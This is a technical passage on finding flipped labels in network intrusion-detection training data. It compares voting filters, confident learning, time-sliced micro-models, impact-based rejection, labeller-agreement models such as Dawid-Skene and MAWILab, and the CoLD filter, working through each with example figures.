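Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data is scarce and the majority filter when it is plentiful. Benign traffic is plentiful, which favors the majority filter. It leaves 208 flips in the data, compared with 976 for the consensus filter, but it discards 2,520 of 90,000 correct labels (2.8%). Those labels belong mostly to unusual benign traffic, such as the nightly backup that resembles data theft, and a detector trained without them may raise an alarm every night.

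Their most detailed measurements come from satellite data on 3,398 places in 11 classes of land cover. They swapped labels at random within pairs of classes that experts tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and counted how many of the planted errors each filter found. Each cell below gives the filter's recall, then its precision, both calculated from their counts.

| Share of labels corrupted | Nearest neighbour alone | Majority of three | Consensus of three |
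|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 93%, 16% | 95%, 18% | 86%, 35% |
| 14.2% | 76%, 34% | 82%, 40% | 58%, 57% |
| 29.4% | 58%, 43% | 63%, 48% | 34%, 58% |

The filters rank in the same order as in the worked example, but the consensus filter's precision is far lower. At the lowest error rate, about two-thirds of the labels it flagged were not planted errors. Some of these may have been mistakes already in the data, since the maps the labels came from conflicted over most of the Earth's land surface.

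Removing the flagged examples still improved accuracy. With 14.2% of labels corrupted, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate on uncorrupted test data when trained without filtering, 82.8% after consensus filtering and 85.0% after majority filtering. With no planted errors, its accuracy was 87.3%. Deploying the three models as a voting detector did not remove the need for filtering. At the same noise level, the vote was 80.1% accurate without filtering and about 85% accurate with it.

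### When the models err together

The calculation for three models assumes that their errors are independent, but Brodley and Friedl's measurements show that they can be far from independent. At the lowest noise level, the nearest-neighbour classifier alone disagreed with 18% of the correct labels. Three independent models with that error rate would all disagree with the same correct label 0.6% of the time, but the measured rate was 6%. Mistakes already in the labels may explain part of this tenfold difference, but models that fail on the same examples would also produce it.

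Shared training data is one reason for such failures. The three algorithms train on the same 75,000 flows, with the same flips among them and the same features. If a benign service appears only a few times in the data, all three have too little to learn from. If most of the flows that resemble a port scan have flipped labels, all three learn that such flows are benign. (Some filters for network traffic give each model different features instead of different flows, to reduce what the models have in common.)

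A small correlation between the models' errors sharply lowers the consensus filter's precision. Suppose the three models always make the same prediction on a tenth of the flows and err independently on the rest, with their individual error rates unchanged. The filter then flags 981 correct labels instead of 90, and its precision falls from 92% to 52%.

A majority filter can remove most of a rare class, as it did with Brodley and Friedl's data on bush fires. The task was to predict how severe a fire would be on a given day, and on about 70% of days there was no fire. Before any errors were planted, the filter removed 923 of the 972 training examples with a fire and only 16% of those without one. Filtering still raised a decision tree's accuracy from 62.0% to 70.6%, because predicting "no fire" every day is right about 70% of the time. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the features could not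 separate the severity levels or that the original labels were too subjective. A defender who judged a filter for intrusion data by accuracy could accept one that deletes most of the attacks.

All of these experiments used random errors. Brodley and Friedl warn that if one mechanism labelled the whole dataset, every fold contains the same systematic errors, and high cross-validation accuracy may only mean that the model has learned them. An attacker can create this situation by flipping most of a rare class. Adding a fourth or fifth algorithm does not help.

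### Confident learning

A vote uses only each model's most probable class. This works badly when classes are unbalanced, because a model trained mostly on benign traffic may consider even a typical port scan more likely to be benign. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, instead compare each probability with what is normal for its class. Their method needs only the labels and the out-of-fold probabilities from a single model of any kind:

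- Threshold for class j = the mean probability of j over all flows labelled j.
- A flow counts as class j if its probability of j is at least the threshold for j. If several classes pass, the flow counts as the most probable of them. If none passes, the method leaves the flow out of the count.

Here is the calculation for eight flows, five labelled benign and three labelled port scan.

| Flow | Label | Probability of benign | Probability of port scan | Counts as |
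|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | Benign |
| B | Benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | Benign |
| C | Benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | Benign |
| D | Benign | 0.55 | 0.45 | Port scan |
| E | Benign | 0.70 | 0.30 | Neither |
| F | Port scan | 0.45 | 0.55 | Port scan |
| G | Port scan | 0.60 | 0.40 | Port scan |
| H | Port scan | 0.75 | 0.25 | Neither |

The benign threshold is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.80, and the port-scan threshold is (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.40. Flow D is labeled "benign" but counts as a port scan, so it is the suspect. A filter that used only the most probable class would flag G and H instead of D.

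Northcutt and colleagues call the resulting table of counts the confident joint. Entries off the diagonal are suspected errors.

| | Counts as benign | Counts as port scan |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled port scan | 0 | 2 |

The method then scales up each row to account for the flows it left out. The benign row counts four of the five flows labelled benign, so its entries become 3.75 and 1.25. The port-scan row becomes 0 and 3. The method therefore estimates that 1.25 of the eight flows, or 16%, are port scans labelled benign.

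The last step, called pruning, is to decide which flows to remove. By default, the method removes the flows counted off the diagonal. Another option is to remove as many flows from each label as the estimated number of errors for that label, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability. A finer version does this for each pair of classes and ranks the flows by the probability of the suspected class minus that of the given label. All three options remove D here. A defender concerned only about attacks relabelled as "benign" can prune the benign row alone, and the entries in that row also give an estimate of which attacks the flips conceal.

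Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Symmetric and asymmetric noise both fit this assumption, but an attacker who picks particular flows to mislabel violates it. They prove that, under this assumption, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if errors in the predicted probabilities never push a probability across its threshold and each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

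In theory, that condition allows more than half of a class to be flipped. Suppose an attacker flips 664 of the 738 botnet labels in the corrected CICIDS-2017 at random. A model with ideal probabilities would give every botnet flow a 0.10 chance of being labelled "botnet" and a 0.90 chance of being labelled "benign", so a vote would accept all 664 flips. But the botnet threshold is also 0.10, and the benign threshold is close to 1, so confident learning counts the flips as botnet traffic and flags them. This works only because the flips' botnet probability exactly equals the threshold. A real model's probabilities would scatter around 0.10, and roughly half the flips could fall below it. If the attacker flips all 738 labels, no botnet labels remain to calculate a threshold from.

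Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. They changed 20% of the labels at random, with different rates for different pairs of classes. In one such test, the default method had a recall of 86% and a precision of 67%, so it flagged about 11% of the correct labels. At the same rates, it would flag 1,720 of the 2,000 flips in the worked example along with about 9,500 correct labels, for a precision of 15%, which is no better than the single model in the earlier table.

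The quality of the flags also depends on the model. Northcutt and colleagues used a simple linear classifier on Amazon reviews, 79% of which had five stars, and found most of the suspected errors reasonable. The exceptions were sarcastic reviews, because the classifier could not recognise sarcasm. A model of network traffic could make a similar mistake with an unusual administrative tool whose flow features resemble those of an attack.

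### Votes from separate time slices

Random folds spread the attacker's flips evenly over all the models. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) instead splits the data by time, so that a short attack affects only a few models. Its detectors learn what normal packets look like and report anything else. They use no labels but treat all training traffic as normal, so an attack in that traffic is like an attack flow whose label was flipped to "benign".

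Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers, about four million packets with content. They divided the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each, which gave 100 "micro-models". Every micro-model then judged every packet in the next 100 hours:

- score of a packet = (sum of the weights of the models that find it abnormal) / (sum of all weights)

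The weights are either equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. If the score is above a threshold V, the packet goes into a separate set of abnormal traffic. The final detector trains on the remaining packets and is tested on the last 100 hours.

The method assumes that any one attack appears in few slices. Micro-models trained on slices that contain the attack may classify it as normal, so enough of the others have to flag it. With equal weights and V = 0.45, the attack has to be absent from more than 45% of the slices. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail during a distributed denial-of-service attack or while a worm is spreading. Because each slice trains only one model, an attacker who corrupts one slice can change only one vote. Later work uses this property to derive provable guarantees.

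They tried the method with two detectors, Anagram and Payl. The table compares training on all the traffic with training on the filtered traffic.

| Detector | Server | Attack packets detected, unfiltered | Attack packets detected, filtered | False-alarm rate, unfiltered | False-alarm rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
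| Anagram | lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl | www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

When trained on unfiltered data, Anagram detected no attack packets, because its model of normal traffic included the same attacks. The improvement from filtering is large, but the test contained only 70 to 99 attack packets per server, all from attacks on one kind of web forum. Cretu and colleagues also chose the value of V that gave the best detection, which a defender without known attacks could not do. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.34% meant about 2,200 false alarms on the www server, compared with 70 attack packets.

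They then tested the effect of an attack that is always present by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. As a remedy, they suggest that several sites share their models of abnormal traffic. They reason that an attacker is unlikely to saturate all of them at once.

Time slices are less suitable for training a classifier than for training a model of normal traffic. A model of normal traffic can flag an attack that was absent from its training data, but a classifier can only predict classes that appear in its training labels. If a botnet was active in only one three-hour slice, a classifier trained on another slice cannot predict "botnet".

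### Keeping near-duplicates in the same fold

Out-of-fold prediction fails for a flow if the training data contains a near-copy of it. Near-copies are common in network traffic because a scanning tool may send thousands of probes that differ only in destination port.

If an attacker flips the labels of 20 nearly identical port scans to "benign" and the defender assigns flows to four folds at random, the model that judges any one of the scans will have trained on about 14 of the others, all labelled "benign". Even though the scan itself was held out, the model will probably predict "benign" because of these near-copies, so the flipped label won't be flagged.

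Random flips have the opposite effect. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, about 16 of the 20 scans keep the correct label. A model that checks one of the flipped scans trains on about 12 correctly labelled copies and two flipped ones, so it predicts "port scan" and the filter flags the label. An experiment with random flips and random folds can therefore make a filter look much better than it would be against an attacker who flips whole runs of a tool.

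To prevent the leak, the defender should keep each group of related flows in a single fold. A group might contain all flows between the same two hosts within the same hour or day. All 20 copies are then in one fold, and the model that predicts their labels has to rely on port scans from other hosts or times. If a tool runs for several days or from many addresses, the defender also has to group flows with similar features.

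Splitting the folds by day could help find the missing port-scan labels in CICIDS-2017. The original data labels Friday's port scans but not Thursday's. With random folds, a model can train on some of Thursday's scans and learn to treat their particular features as benign. If Thursday is its own fold, the model used to check it learns about port scans only from Friday, so its predictions are more likely to disagree with Thursday's labels. Nobody in the work described here has run this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

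Grouping works less well when an attack occurs on only one day or comes from only one host, because the model used to check the attack's labels was trained without any examples of it. That model may flag the correct attack labels and miss the flipped ones. It may also flag the labels of a benign service that started that day. Before relying on the flags, the defender should check that each attack class appears in at least two groups, in different folds.

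### Rejecting data by its effect on the detector

Reject on negative impact (RONI) does not compare labels with predictions for the same flows. It measures how training on a batch of data changes the detector's performance on a trusted set, a small set of flows whose labels have been checked by a route the attacker could not reach:

1. Train the detector on a base set and measure its performance on the trusted set.
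2. Add the batch, train again and measure again.
3. Reject the batch if performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance.

Testing a model on trusted data can catch harmful training data even when the labels are correct. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a spam filter that uses correctly labeled spam containing many words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages starts to block legitimate mail, which a test on trusted messages would reveal.

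RONI needs one training run for every batch, plus one for the base set. If training takes a minute, testing each of the 92,000 benign-labelled flows in the worked example separately would take 64 days. Batches of 1,000 would reduce that to about an hour and a half. However, almost every random batch of 1,000 would contain about 22 flips, so none would stand out. Batches are more informative when they group labels the attacker might have flipped together, such as all labels from one analyst account or one hour of traffic.

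Li (2021), in *Identifying Mislabeling in Machine Learning Based Intrusion Detection System*, studies two related measures, leave-one-out value and Data Shapley, on CICIDS-2017. The leave-one-out value of a flow is the detector's performance with all the data minus its performance without that flow. It is close to zero for a flow with many near-copies, because they remain in the training data when the flow is removed. Data Shapley avoids this by adding flows to the training set in random order and averaging each flow's effect on performance across many orders. It needs about three times as many orders as there are flows, and each order can require a training run for every flow. For 92,000 flows, that is up to 25 billion runs, although stopping each order early reduces the number.

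Li therefore assigns values to groups of flows. In a trial with 420 flows in 140 groups and 40% of the labels flipped at random, removing the lowest-valued groups raised accuracy from 63% to about 95%. Li then developed a search that repeatedly divides the data into groups to locate the wrong labels. It found 84% of the errors when labels were flipped at random and 78% when one data source concealed its attacks. The reported precision of 100% in both cases means that every flagged group contained at least one wrong label, so it cannot be compared with the filter precisions above. Li reports low recall when only one kind of attack was mislabelled, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

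Both RONI and Li's search need correctly labelled test data that includes the attack in question. If the trusted set has no botnet flows, a batch that teaches the detector to ignore botnets causes no measurable harm. If the set has only five, missing one more of them lowers botnet recall by 20 percentage points, and random variation between training runs could easily cause the same drop.

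## Flagging labels by comparing independent labellers

Models trained on different parts of a dataset all learn from the suspect labels, so if an attacker has flipped most of an attack class, they all learn the flipped labels. A rule engine, a threat-intelligence list or an analyst can label the same flow without using those labels. If several such labellers label a flow as an attack but the dataset labels it benign, the dataset's label is probably wrong, provided the labellers worked independently of each other.

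### Collecting several labels for one flow

A defender can usually use four kinds of labeller. A rule engine can reprocess the recorded packets and raise alerts. A threat-intelligence list labels any flow to or from a listed address. An anomaly detector, which models normal traffic and reports departures from it, can flag attacks that have no signature yet. Analysts can label a sample of the flows.

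These sources describe traffic in different units. An alert refers to a packet and a list entry to an address. An anomaly detector may report one host over several minutes, and an analyst's ticket may cover a whole incident. The defender has to convert all of them into labels for flows:

1. Correct the clocks to a common time. If the network rewrites addresses between two sensors, undo the rewriting.
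2. Match alerts to flows by addresses, ports and protocol, in both directions, because the flow record may have the source and destination reversed.
3. Attach an alert to a flow only if its time falls between the flow's first and last packets, with a small tolerance for clock error.
4. Apply a list entry only to flows from the period in which the entry was valid.
5. Record "attack", "benign" or "no opinion" for each labeller.

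The "no opinion" label prevents the common mistake of treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a flow is benign. *Datasets are not Enough* (2021), a survey of labelling methods, describes rule engines and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers) as seriously flawed sources of "normal" labels, because the traffic they leave unmarked may contain undetected attacks.

Labels also become less accurate when a flow inherits them from something larger. In the same survey's example, an attacker connects to a file server to send an exploit. Only the packets carrying the exploit are malicious, but a rule that marks all honeypot traffic as malicious covers the whole connection. *SoK* (2026), an audit of 14 datasets of encrypted traffic, found that in 8 of 23 cases the task researchers claimed for the labels conflicted with the record of how the labels arose. It links such conflicts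 to labels that are valid only for a unit larger than a flow.

### Unanimity, majority vote and estimated error rates

Suppose three labellers each catch 80% of attacks and clear 98% of benign flows, and attacks are 10% of traffic. Two of them label a flow "attack" and the third labels it "benign". If their errors are independent once the true class is fixed, then

- probability of attack = (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 97%

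The table gives the expected result for every possible vote on 100,000 flows.

| Labellers voting "attack" | Attacks | Benign flows | Chance that such a flow is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,120 | 1 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 3,840 | 106 | 97% |
| 1 | 960 | 5,186 | 16% |
| 0 | 80 | 84,707 | 0.1% |

If the defender builds training labels from these votes, a majority vote mislabels 1,040 attacks as benign and 107 benign flows as attacks. Requiring a unanimous vote for the "attack" label reduces the number of mislabelled benign flows to one but raises the number of mislabelled attacks to 4,880.

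According to Yao and colleagues, when several detection systems vote on labels, operators usually tune the vote to minimise false alarms so that the system remains usable. As a result, a large amount of attack traffic is labelled benign, which makes the label noise asymmetric even without an attacker. If someone then flips 2,000 more labels from attack to benign, those flips are hidden among thousands of accidental errors of the same kind.

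A plain vote also gives a poor labeller as much influence as a good one. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) simulated 10,000 labellers by training each on 200 images of handwritten digits, and their accuracy varied widely even when none was adversarial. Weighting votes by overall accuracy does not fix this when one class dominates. In slides for a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) showed a paid online worker who had rated almost every website as suitable for a general audience, including pornographic ones. A labeller that called every flow benign would likewise have high accuracy but contribute no information.

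Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for patient records, where several observers record the same fact and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each labeller a separate error rate for each true class and estimates those rates together with the true labels. Write q(i, c) for the probability that flow i belongs to class c, p(c) for the share of class c in the traffic, and e(w, k, c) for the chance that labeller w gives label k to a flow of class c. The procedure is:

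1. Start from the majority vote: set q(i, c) to 1 for the class with the most votes and to 0 for the others.
2. Update the error rates: e(w, k, c) = (sum of q(i, c) over flows that w labelled k) / (sum of q(i, c) over all flows that w labelled). Set p(c) to the mean of q(i, c) over all flows.
3. Update the labels: q(i, c) = p(c) × (product over labellers w of e(w, label that w gave i, c)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.
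4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

From the counts in the table, step 2 first estimates each labeller's catch rate at 85%. This is too high because a labeller's own vote helps decide which flows count as attacks. The second round gives 83%, and the estimates eventually settle at the true 80%. The estimated chance that a flow with two attack votes is an attack rises from 96% after the first round to 97%.

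The defender can estimate each labeller's error rates well because each one labels thousands of flows, but the label of any single flow still depends on three votes. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), which studies how to combine crowd workers' answers, lists three or fewer labels per item and adversarial workers among the difficult conditions. A defender checking for flipped labels may face both conditions.

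### When two labellers share a source

Now suppose that the two labellers that voted "attack" copy the same feed. The second vote adds nothing to the first, so one of the factors drops out:

- probability of attack = (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 48%

The votes are the same as those that gave 97%. Independence matters more than the number of labellers. If two independent labellers both report an attack, the probability of an attack is 99.4%, but if ten copies of one feed all report an attack, it is only 82%.

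The Dawid-Skene model assumes that labellers make errors independently, so its error estimates are wrong when one labeller copies another. Two labellers that always agree outvote the third whenever it disagrees, even though the third is the only independent check on the copied feed. The first update therefore puts the two matching labellers' error rates at zero, and later updates leave them there. The third labeller's estimated catch rate falls from 80% to 66%, because the model counts the feed's 1,800 false alarms as real attacks, nearly all of which the third labeller "misses". The model also counts the attacks that only the third labeller detects as false alarms.

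Before combining labels, a defender can look for shared sources in several ways:

- **Inputs.** List the feeds, rule sets and databases behind each labeller. A rule engine may import addresses from the same blocklist that serves as the threat-intelligence labeller.
- **What analysts saw.** An analyst who opens a flow because of an alert already knows the rule engine's answer. Some analysts should label flows without seeing the other labels.
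- **Training data.** An anomaly detector that engineers tuned on old alerts will partly repeat them. A model that takes addresses as features can also learn a blocklist by heart. On one dataset in the *SoK* audit, a rule that used only the destination address had a balanced accuracy (mean recall over the classes) of 62%, compared with 0.3% for guessing.
- **Processing and access.** If all labellers read flow records from one program, a reversed source address can mislead them all. If one account can edit all their outputs, an attacker needs only that account.
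- **Shared mistakes.** On a trusted set, two independent labellers that each get 2% of benign flows wrong should both be wrong on about 4 in 10,000. A count of 40 would suggest a common source, or benign traffic that is hard for both.
- **Removal.** Switch off one feed in a test copy of the system and record which labellers' outputs change.

Labellers with nothing in common can still miss the same attacks because some attacks are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose that none of the three labellers can detect a tenth of attacks, and that each catches 89% of the rest, so its overall catch rate is still 80%. Of 10,000 attacks, 1,012 would then get three benign votes, compared with 80 if the labellers' errors were independent. *Whose Vote Should Count More* adds a difficulty value for each item to the labellers' error rates, and its model outperformed majority voting on image labels. For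 traffic, a unanimous "benign" vote is weaker evidence on slow, encrypted flows than on ordinary web browsing.

### Combining anomaly detectors in MAWILab

MAWILab is a large attempt to label real traffic by comparing detectors, without an attack schedule or an analyst. It covers the MAWI archive of daily recordings from a trans-Pacific internet link. Fontugne (2011), in *Increasing Reliability in Network Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran four anomaly detectors based on different statistical techniques. Each ran at an optimal, a sensitive and a conservative setting, which produced 12 sets of alarms.

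Some of the detectors report hosts and others report flows or packets, so Fontugne aligned the alarms by the traffic they cover. If E1 and E2 are the sets of flows behind two alarms, then

- similarity = (number of flows in both E1 and E2) / (number of flows in the smaller set)

The similarity is 1 if one alarm's traffic contains all of the other's. Fontugne linked alarms that shared traffic, then used a clustering algorithm to find groups of densely linked alarms, which he calls communities. Each community stands for one suspected event. Comparing flows rather than packets left far fewer alarms without a match. The largest communities were less reliable because their alarms often shared only a port, such as 80 for web traffic. A label on such a community could cover many unrelated flows.

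For each community, a detector's score is the share of its three settings that raised an alarm there. Fontugne compared four ways to decide whether to accept a community as anomalous. The first three accept it if the average, minimum or maximum of the four detectors' scores, respectively, is above 0.5. The average can exceed 0.5 only if at least three detectors raise alarms. The fourth method, SCANN, compresses the table of 12 votes, one per detector setting, so that votes that don't help separate communities have less influence. It then accepts a community if its votes are closer to a unanimous "yes" than to a unanimous "no".

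SCANN can therefore accept an event that only one detector reported, depending on the detector. Over nine years of traffic, it accepted 2,467 communities that only Fontugne's own detector had found, but just 8 that only a detector based on principal component analysis had found. The latter detector raised many alarms, but they rarely matched the other detectors' alarms.

The traffic had no verified labels, so Fontugne marked communities as attacks using simple rules based on ports and packet flags. By that measure, SCANN separated attacks from other traffic best. The most accurate single detector had missed about half of the attack communities that SCANN accepted. The conference paper *MAWILab* summarises this as finding twice as many anomalies as that detector. However, Fontugne's plots suggest that SCANN rejected more attack communities than it accepted, although he notes that the accepted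 ones contained more alarms and more traffic. SCANN did worst from 2003 to 2005, when the Blaster and Sasser worms spread and the detectors reacted to them differently.

The published labels are "anomalous", "suspicious", "notice" and "benign", and "benign" means only that none of the four detectors raised an alarm. For a defender checking a dataset, an "anomalous" label from such a system is a good reason to question the dataset's benign label, but a "benign" label does little to confirm it. Nobody tampered with the detectors in these experiments, so the results do not cover an attacker who can influence one of them.

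### How often analysts disagree

Yao and colleagues support their claim that expert labels are unreliable by reporting that, of 496 samples in a dataset, only 12% received consistent labels from a majority of experts. They cite *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) for this figure. That paper is about estimating the quality of online workers who do small paid tasks, and its abstract mentions neither security experts nor network traffic. The figure is also hard to interpret, because with two possible labels and an odd number of experts, one label always has a majority and every sample would qualify. It may describe a task with many classes, but it is not usable as a rate of disagreement among analysts who label flows.

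A better-documented measurement comes from photographs. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), at least two experts independently reviewed each of 1,934 images, averaging 54 seconds per image. They disagreed on 438 (23%), then settled every disagreement by discussion. Confident learning had flagged nearly half of the images as probable errors, so the sample was harder than average. The disagreement rate for network flows could be higher or lower.

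Discussion helps analysts settle a label, but the defender should store each analyst's label before the discussion begins. Afterwards the analysts have one joint opinion, and counting it as two or three votes is the same mistake as counting the copied feed as a separate vote.

Some disagreement between labellers comes from different labelling policies rather than mistakes. One analyst may label every failed connection to an infected machine's controller as an attack, while another may label them all benign, as Engelen and colleagues did for training. Ipeirotis and colleagues distinguish this consistent bias, which a model can correct, from random error, which it cannot. Analysts can avoid much of the bias by agreeing on a written policy for these cases before they start labelling.

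### Rule-engine alerts as training labels

Because analysts are expensive, many operators would like to train a detector directly on a rule engine's alerts. *Risks of Using Network Intrusion Detection Systems as a Source of Training Labels* (2026), a short Ukrainian conference paper, argues mainly that the resulting labelling errors are one-sided, because attacks without a signature enter the training data as legitimate traffic.

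Errors of this kind affect whole attack types, so they are harder to handle than random errors. *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* (2023) simulated an administrator who had no threat intelligence on certain malware by relabelling all of that malware's traffic as normal. In one dataset, the hidden types were three tools that conceal data in domain name system (DNS) traffic. The test also relabelled normal flows as malicious if their domain names were not among a million popular ones. Most of the existing methods in the comparison performed worse than they had with randomly chosen errors. Because the test combined both changes, it does not isolate the effect of the missing threat intelligence.

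The Ukrainian paper also warns that errors can compound when a model keeps learning from new traffic. Whether this happens depends on how the errors arose. If the rule engine misses one port scan in five at random, a model trained on its alerts still gets mostly correct labels for port scans and may label the missed ones correctly in the next round. But if the engine misses every scan by a particular tool, the model learns that this tool's traffic is benign. When the operator then uses this model to label new traffic, the next model is trained on even more of the tool's traffic labelled benign.

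A model trained on a rule engine's alerts should not count as a labeller independent of that engine. If an attacker disables one signature before the model is next retrained, both the engine and the retrained model may label the attack benign, rather than the engine alone.

The paper's proposed remedies are confidence filters, a buffer that holds new examples back before training, and positive-unlabelled learning. Positive-unlabelled learning treats alerts as known attacks and everything else as unlabelled instead of benign. This suits flips from "attack" to "benign" because training no longer relies on any benign labels, including the attacker's. The paper does not test these remedies against an attacker.

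### When an attacker controls a labeller

In the earlier example of 100,000 flows, 92,000 are labelled benign, of which 2,000 are flipped attacks. Suppose a defender checks these 92,000 flows with the three labellers described above and flags a flow when any, most or all of the labellers label it an attack. An attacker who controls a labeller makes it return "benign" for the flipped flows and doesn't change its other labels. Each cell of the table gives filter recall, then filter precision.

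| Situation | Any labeller disagrees | Majority disagrees | All three disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent labellers | 99%, 27% | 90%, 94% | 51%, 99.9% |
| Attacker controls one of them | 96%, 27% | 64%, 92% | 0%, 0% |
| Two labellers copy one feed | 96%, 35% | 80%, 47% | 64%, 97% |
| Attacker controls the copied feed | 80%, 31% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

These figures assume that the honest labellers catch 80% of the flipped attacks, their usual rate. An attacker who flips only attacks that the labellers tend to miss would have fewer flips flagged.

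With one compromised labeller out of three, the majority filter still finds 64% of the flips, and most of its flags are correct. A filter that requires all three to disagree with a label finds none, because the attacker can block every flag.

Estimated error rates can help identify the compromised labeller, but only if the defender estimates them separately for each kind of attack. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 attacks, including the 190 web-attack flows from the corrected CICIDS-2017, and the attacker makes the compromised labeller mark those 190 as benign. The labeller's catch rate for web attacks drops to zero, but its rate for all attacks falls only from 80% to 78.5%. A rate of zero doesn't prove tampering, because a rule engine with no signatures for web attacks would have the same rate. The defender has to inspect the labeller's rules or test the labeller on a trusted set.

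When the attacker controls a feed that two labellers copy, the majority filter finds no flips and flags 1,800 correct labels. The third labeller still detects 80% of the hidden attacks, but the Dawid-Skene model would treat those detections as the labeller's mistakes. If all three labellers used the feed, they would label every flipped flow benign, so there would be no disagreement to flag.

Agreement with a shared feed can still rule out one kind of tampering. If someone edited the label column after the feed supplied it, the edited labels would differ from a fresh copy of the feed's. This comparison can't reveal a change made in the feed itself. To find that, the defender needs a labeller that works from other evidence, such as an analyst who reads the recorded packets without seeing the feed's label.

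## Filters designed for network traffic

A defender without an independent labeller has only the flows and their suspect labels. Filters based on loss or data splits need nothing more, but most of them come from research on images, and properties of network traffic make wrong labels harder to find. Several groups have therefore built filters for traffic. Most of these compare each flow with similar flows, and they differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

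### Why general filters struggle with traffic

Different kinds of traffic often have similar features. Two malware families that contact their controllers over encrypted connections may produce flows of similar length and size, because the encryption protocol determines much of the exchange. Yang and colleagues call this overlap "local consistency" and measured it on MALTLS-22, one feature at a time. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two classes by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

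- D = largest value of |F_A(v) − F_B(v)| over all values v

F_A(v) is the share of flows in class A whose feature value is at most v. If D was too small to show a difference at the 5% significance level, the two classes counted as similar on that feature.

The dataset's 23 classes form 253 pairs. More than 80 of these pairs were similar on the 20 features ranked lowest by random-forest importance. Classes also overlapped substantially on the 20 highest-ranked features. For example, the malware families Tiggre and Caphaw had almost the same distributions of flow duration and total bytes.

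The count depends partly on class size. With 100 flows in each class, the two curves can be 19 percentage points apart and still count as similar, but with 10,000 flows in each the limit is about 2 points. The test also ignores combinations of features. Two classes may have the same mix of durations and the same mix of sizes, yet long flows may be large in one class and small in the other. Ordinary classifiers in the same paper separate the 23 classes well when the labels are correct, so the classes can be told apart despite the overlap. But the overlap weakens filters that measure distance over all features at once, because features that look similar across classes count as much as the informative ones. A flipped attack may therefore be about as close to benign flows as to other attacks of its kind.

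Repeated flows cause errors in filters that use a flow's nearest neighbours, just as they do in out-of-fold predictions. If a scanning tool produces 150 near-identical flows and an attacker flips all their labels to "benign", the 100 nearest neighbours of each flow may all carry the same wrong label.

Attackers also imitate normal use. If the recorded features contain no trace of an attack, a filter that uses only those features cannot find the flipped label.

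### How CoLD compares parts of a flow

Yang and colleagues' own filter, CoLD, divides a flow's features into groups and checks the label against each group separately. It works in five steps:

1. **Reorder the features.** CoLD computes the correlation between every pair of features and ignores its sign. It links the features into a tree with the highest possible total correlation, then follows the branches from the most correlated pair. Related features, such as packet count and byte count, tend to end up near each other.
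2. **Divide them into overlapping subsets.** If seven features end up in the order 1, 6, 3, 5, 2, 4, 7, the subsets could be {1, 6, 3}, {3, 5, 2} and {2, 4, 7}.
3. **Learn representations without labels.** A neural network called an encoder turns each subset into a list of numbers, its representation. Training makes the representations of subsets from the same flow similar and those from different flows dissimilar. A second network must also be able to rebuild the whole flow from each representation.
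4. **Cluster the representations.** A linear layer transforms each representation, and a mixture of K Gaussians, one for each class, assigns it to a class.
5. **Compare the clusters with the label.** CoLD removes the flow if too many of its subsets fall in a class other than the one on its label.

During step 3, CoLD also replaces some of each flow's features with those of another flow in the batch, so that the encoder cannot rely on any single feature. Repeated flows may interfere with this step, because training treats any two flows in a batch as different and, during a flood, pushes apart flows that are almost identical.

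For a flow with label y and M subsets, CoLD defines the divergence as

- divergence = (1/M) × sum over subsets j of P(class of subset j ≠ y)

Because each subset is assigned to a single class, the probability is either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to

- divergence = (number of subsets whose class differs from y) / M

CoLD removes a flow if its divergence exceeds a threshold ε. With four subsets, the divergence can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Yang and colleagues set ε to zero, so CoLD removes a flow if even one subset disagrees. A consensus filter, by contrast, removes a flow only if every vote goes against its label.

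This choice removes many correct labels, as the worked example of 92,000 benign-labelled flows, 2,000 of them flipped, shows. Suppose each of four subsets disputes a flipped label with probability 0.8 and a correct one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. CoLD would remove 1,997 flipped labels and about 31,000 correct ones. A consensus filter using the same votes would remove 819 flipped labels and 9 correct ones. On MALTLS-22, however, four subsets with an overlap of 0.75 worked best. Subsets that share so many features will often make the same mistake, so in practice their votes are far from independent. If all four always agreed, CoLD would remove 1,600 flipped labels and 9,000 correct ones, as a single model would.

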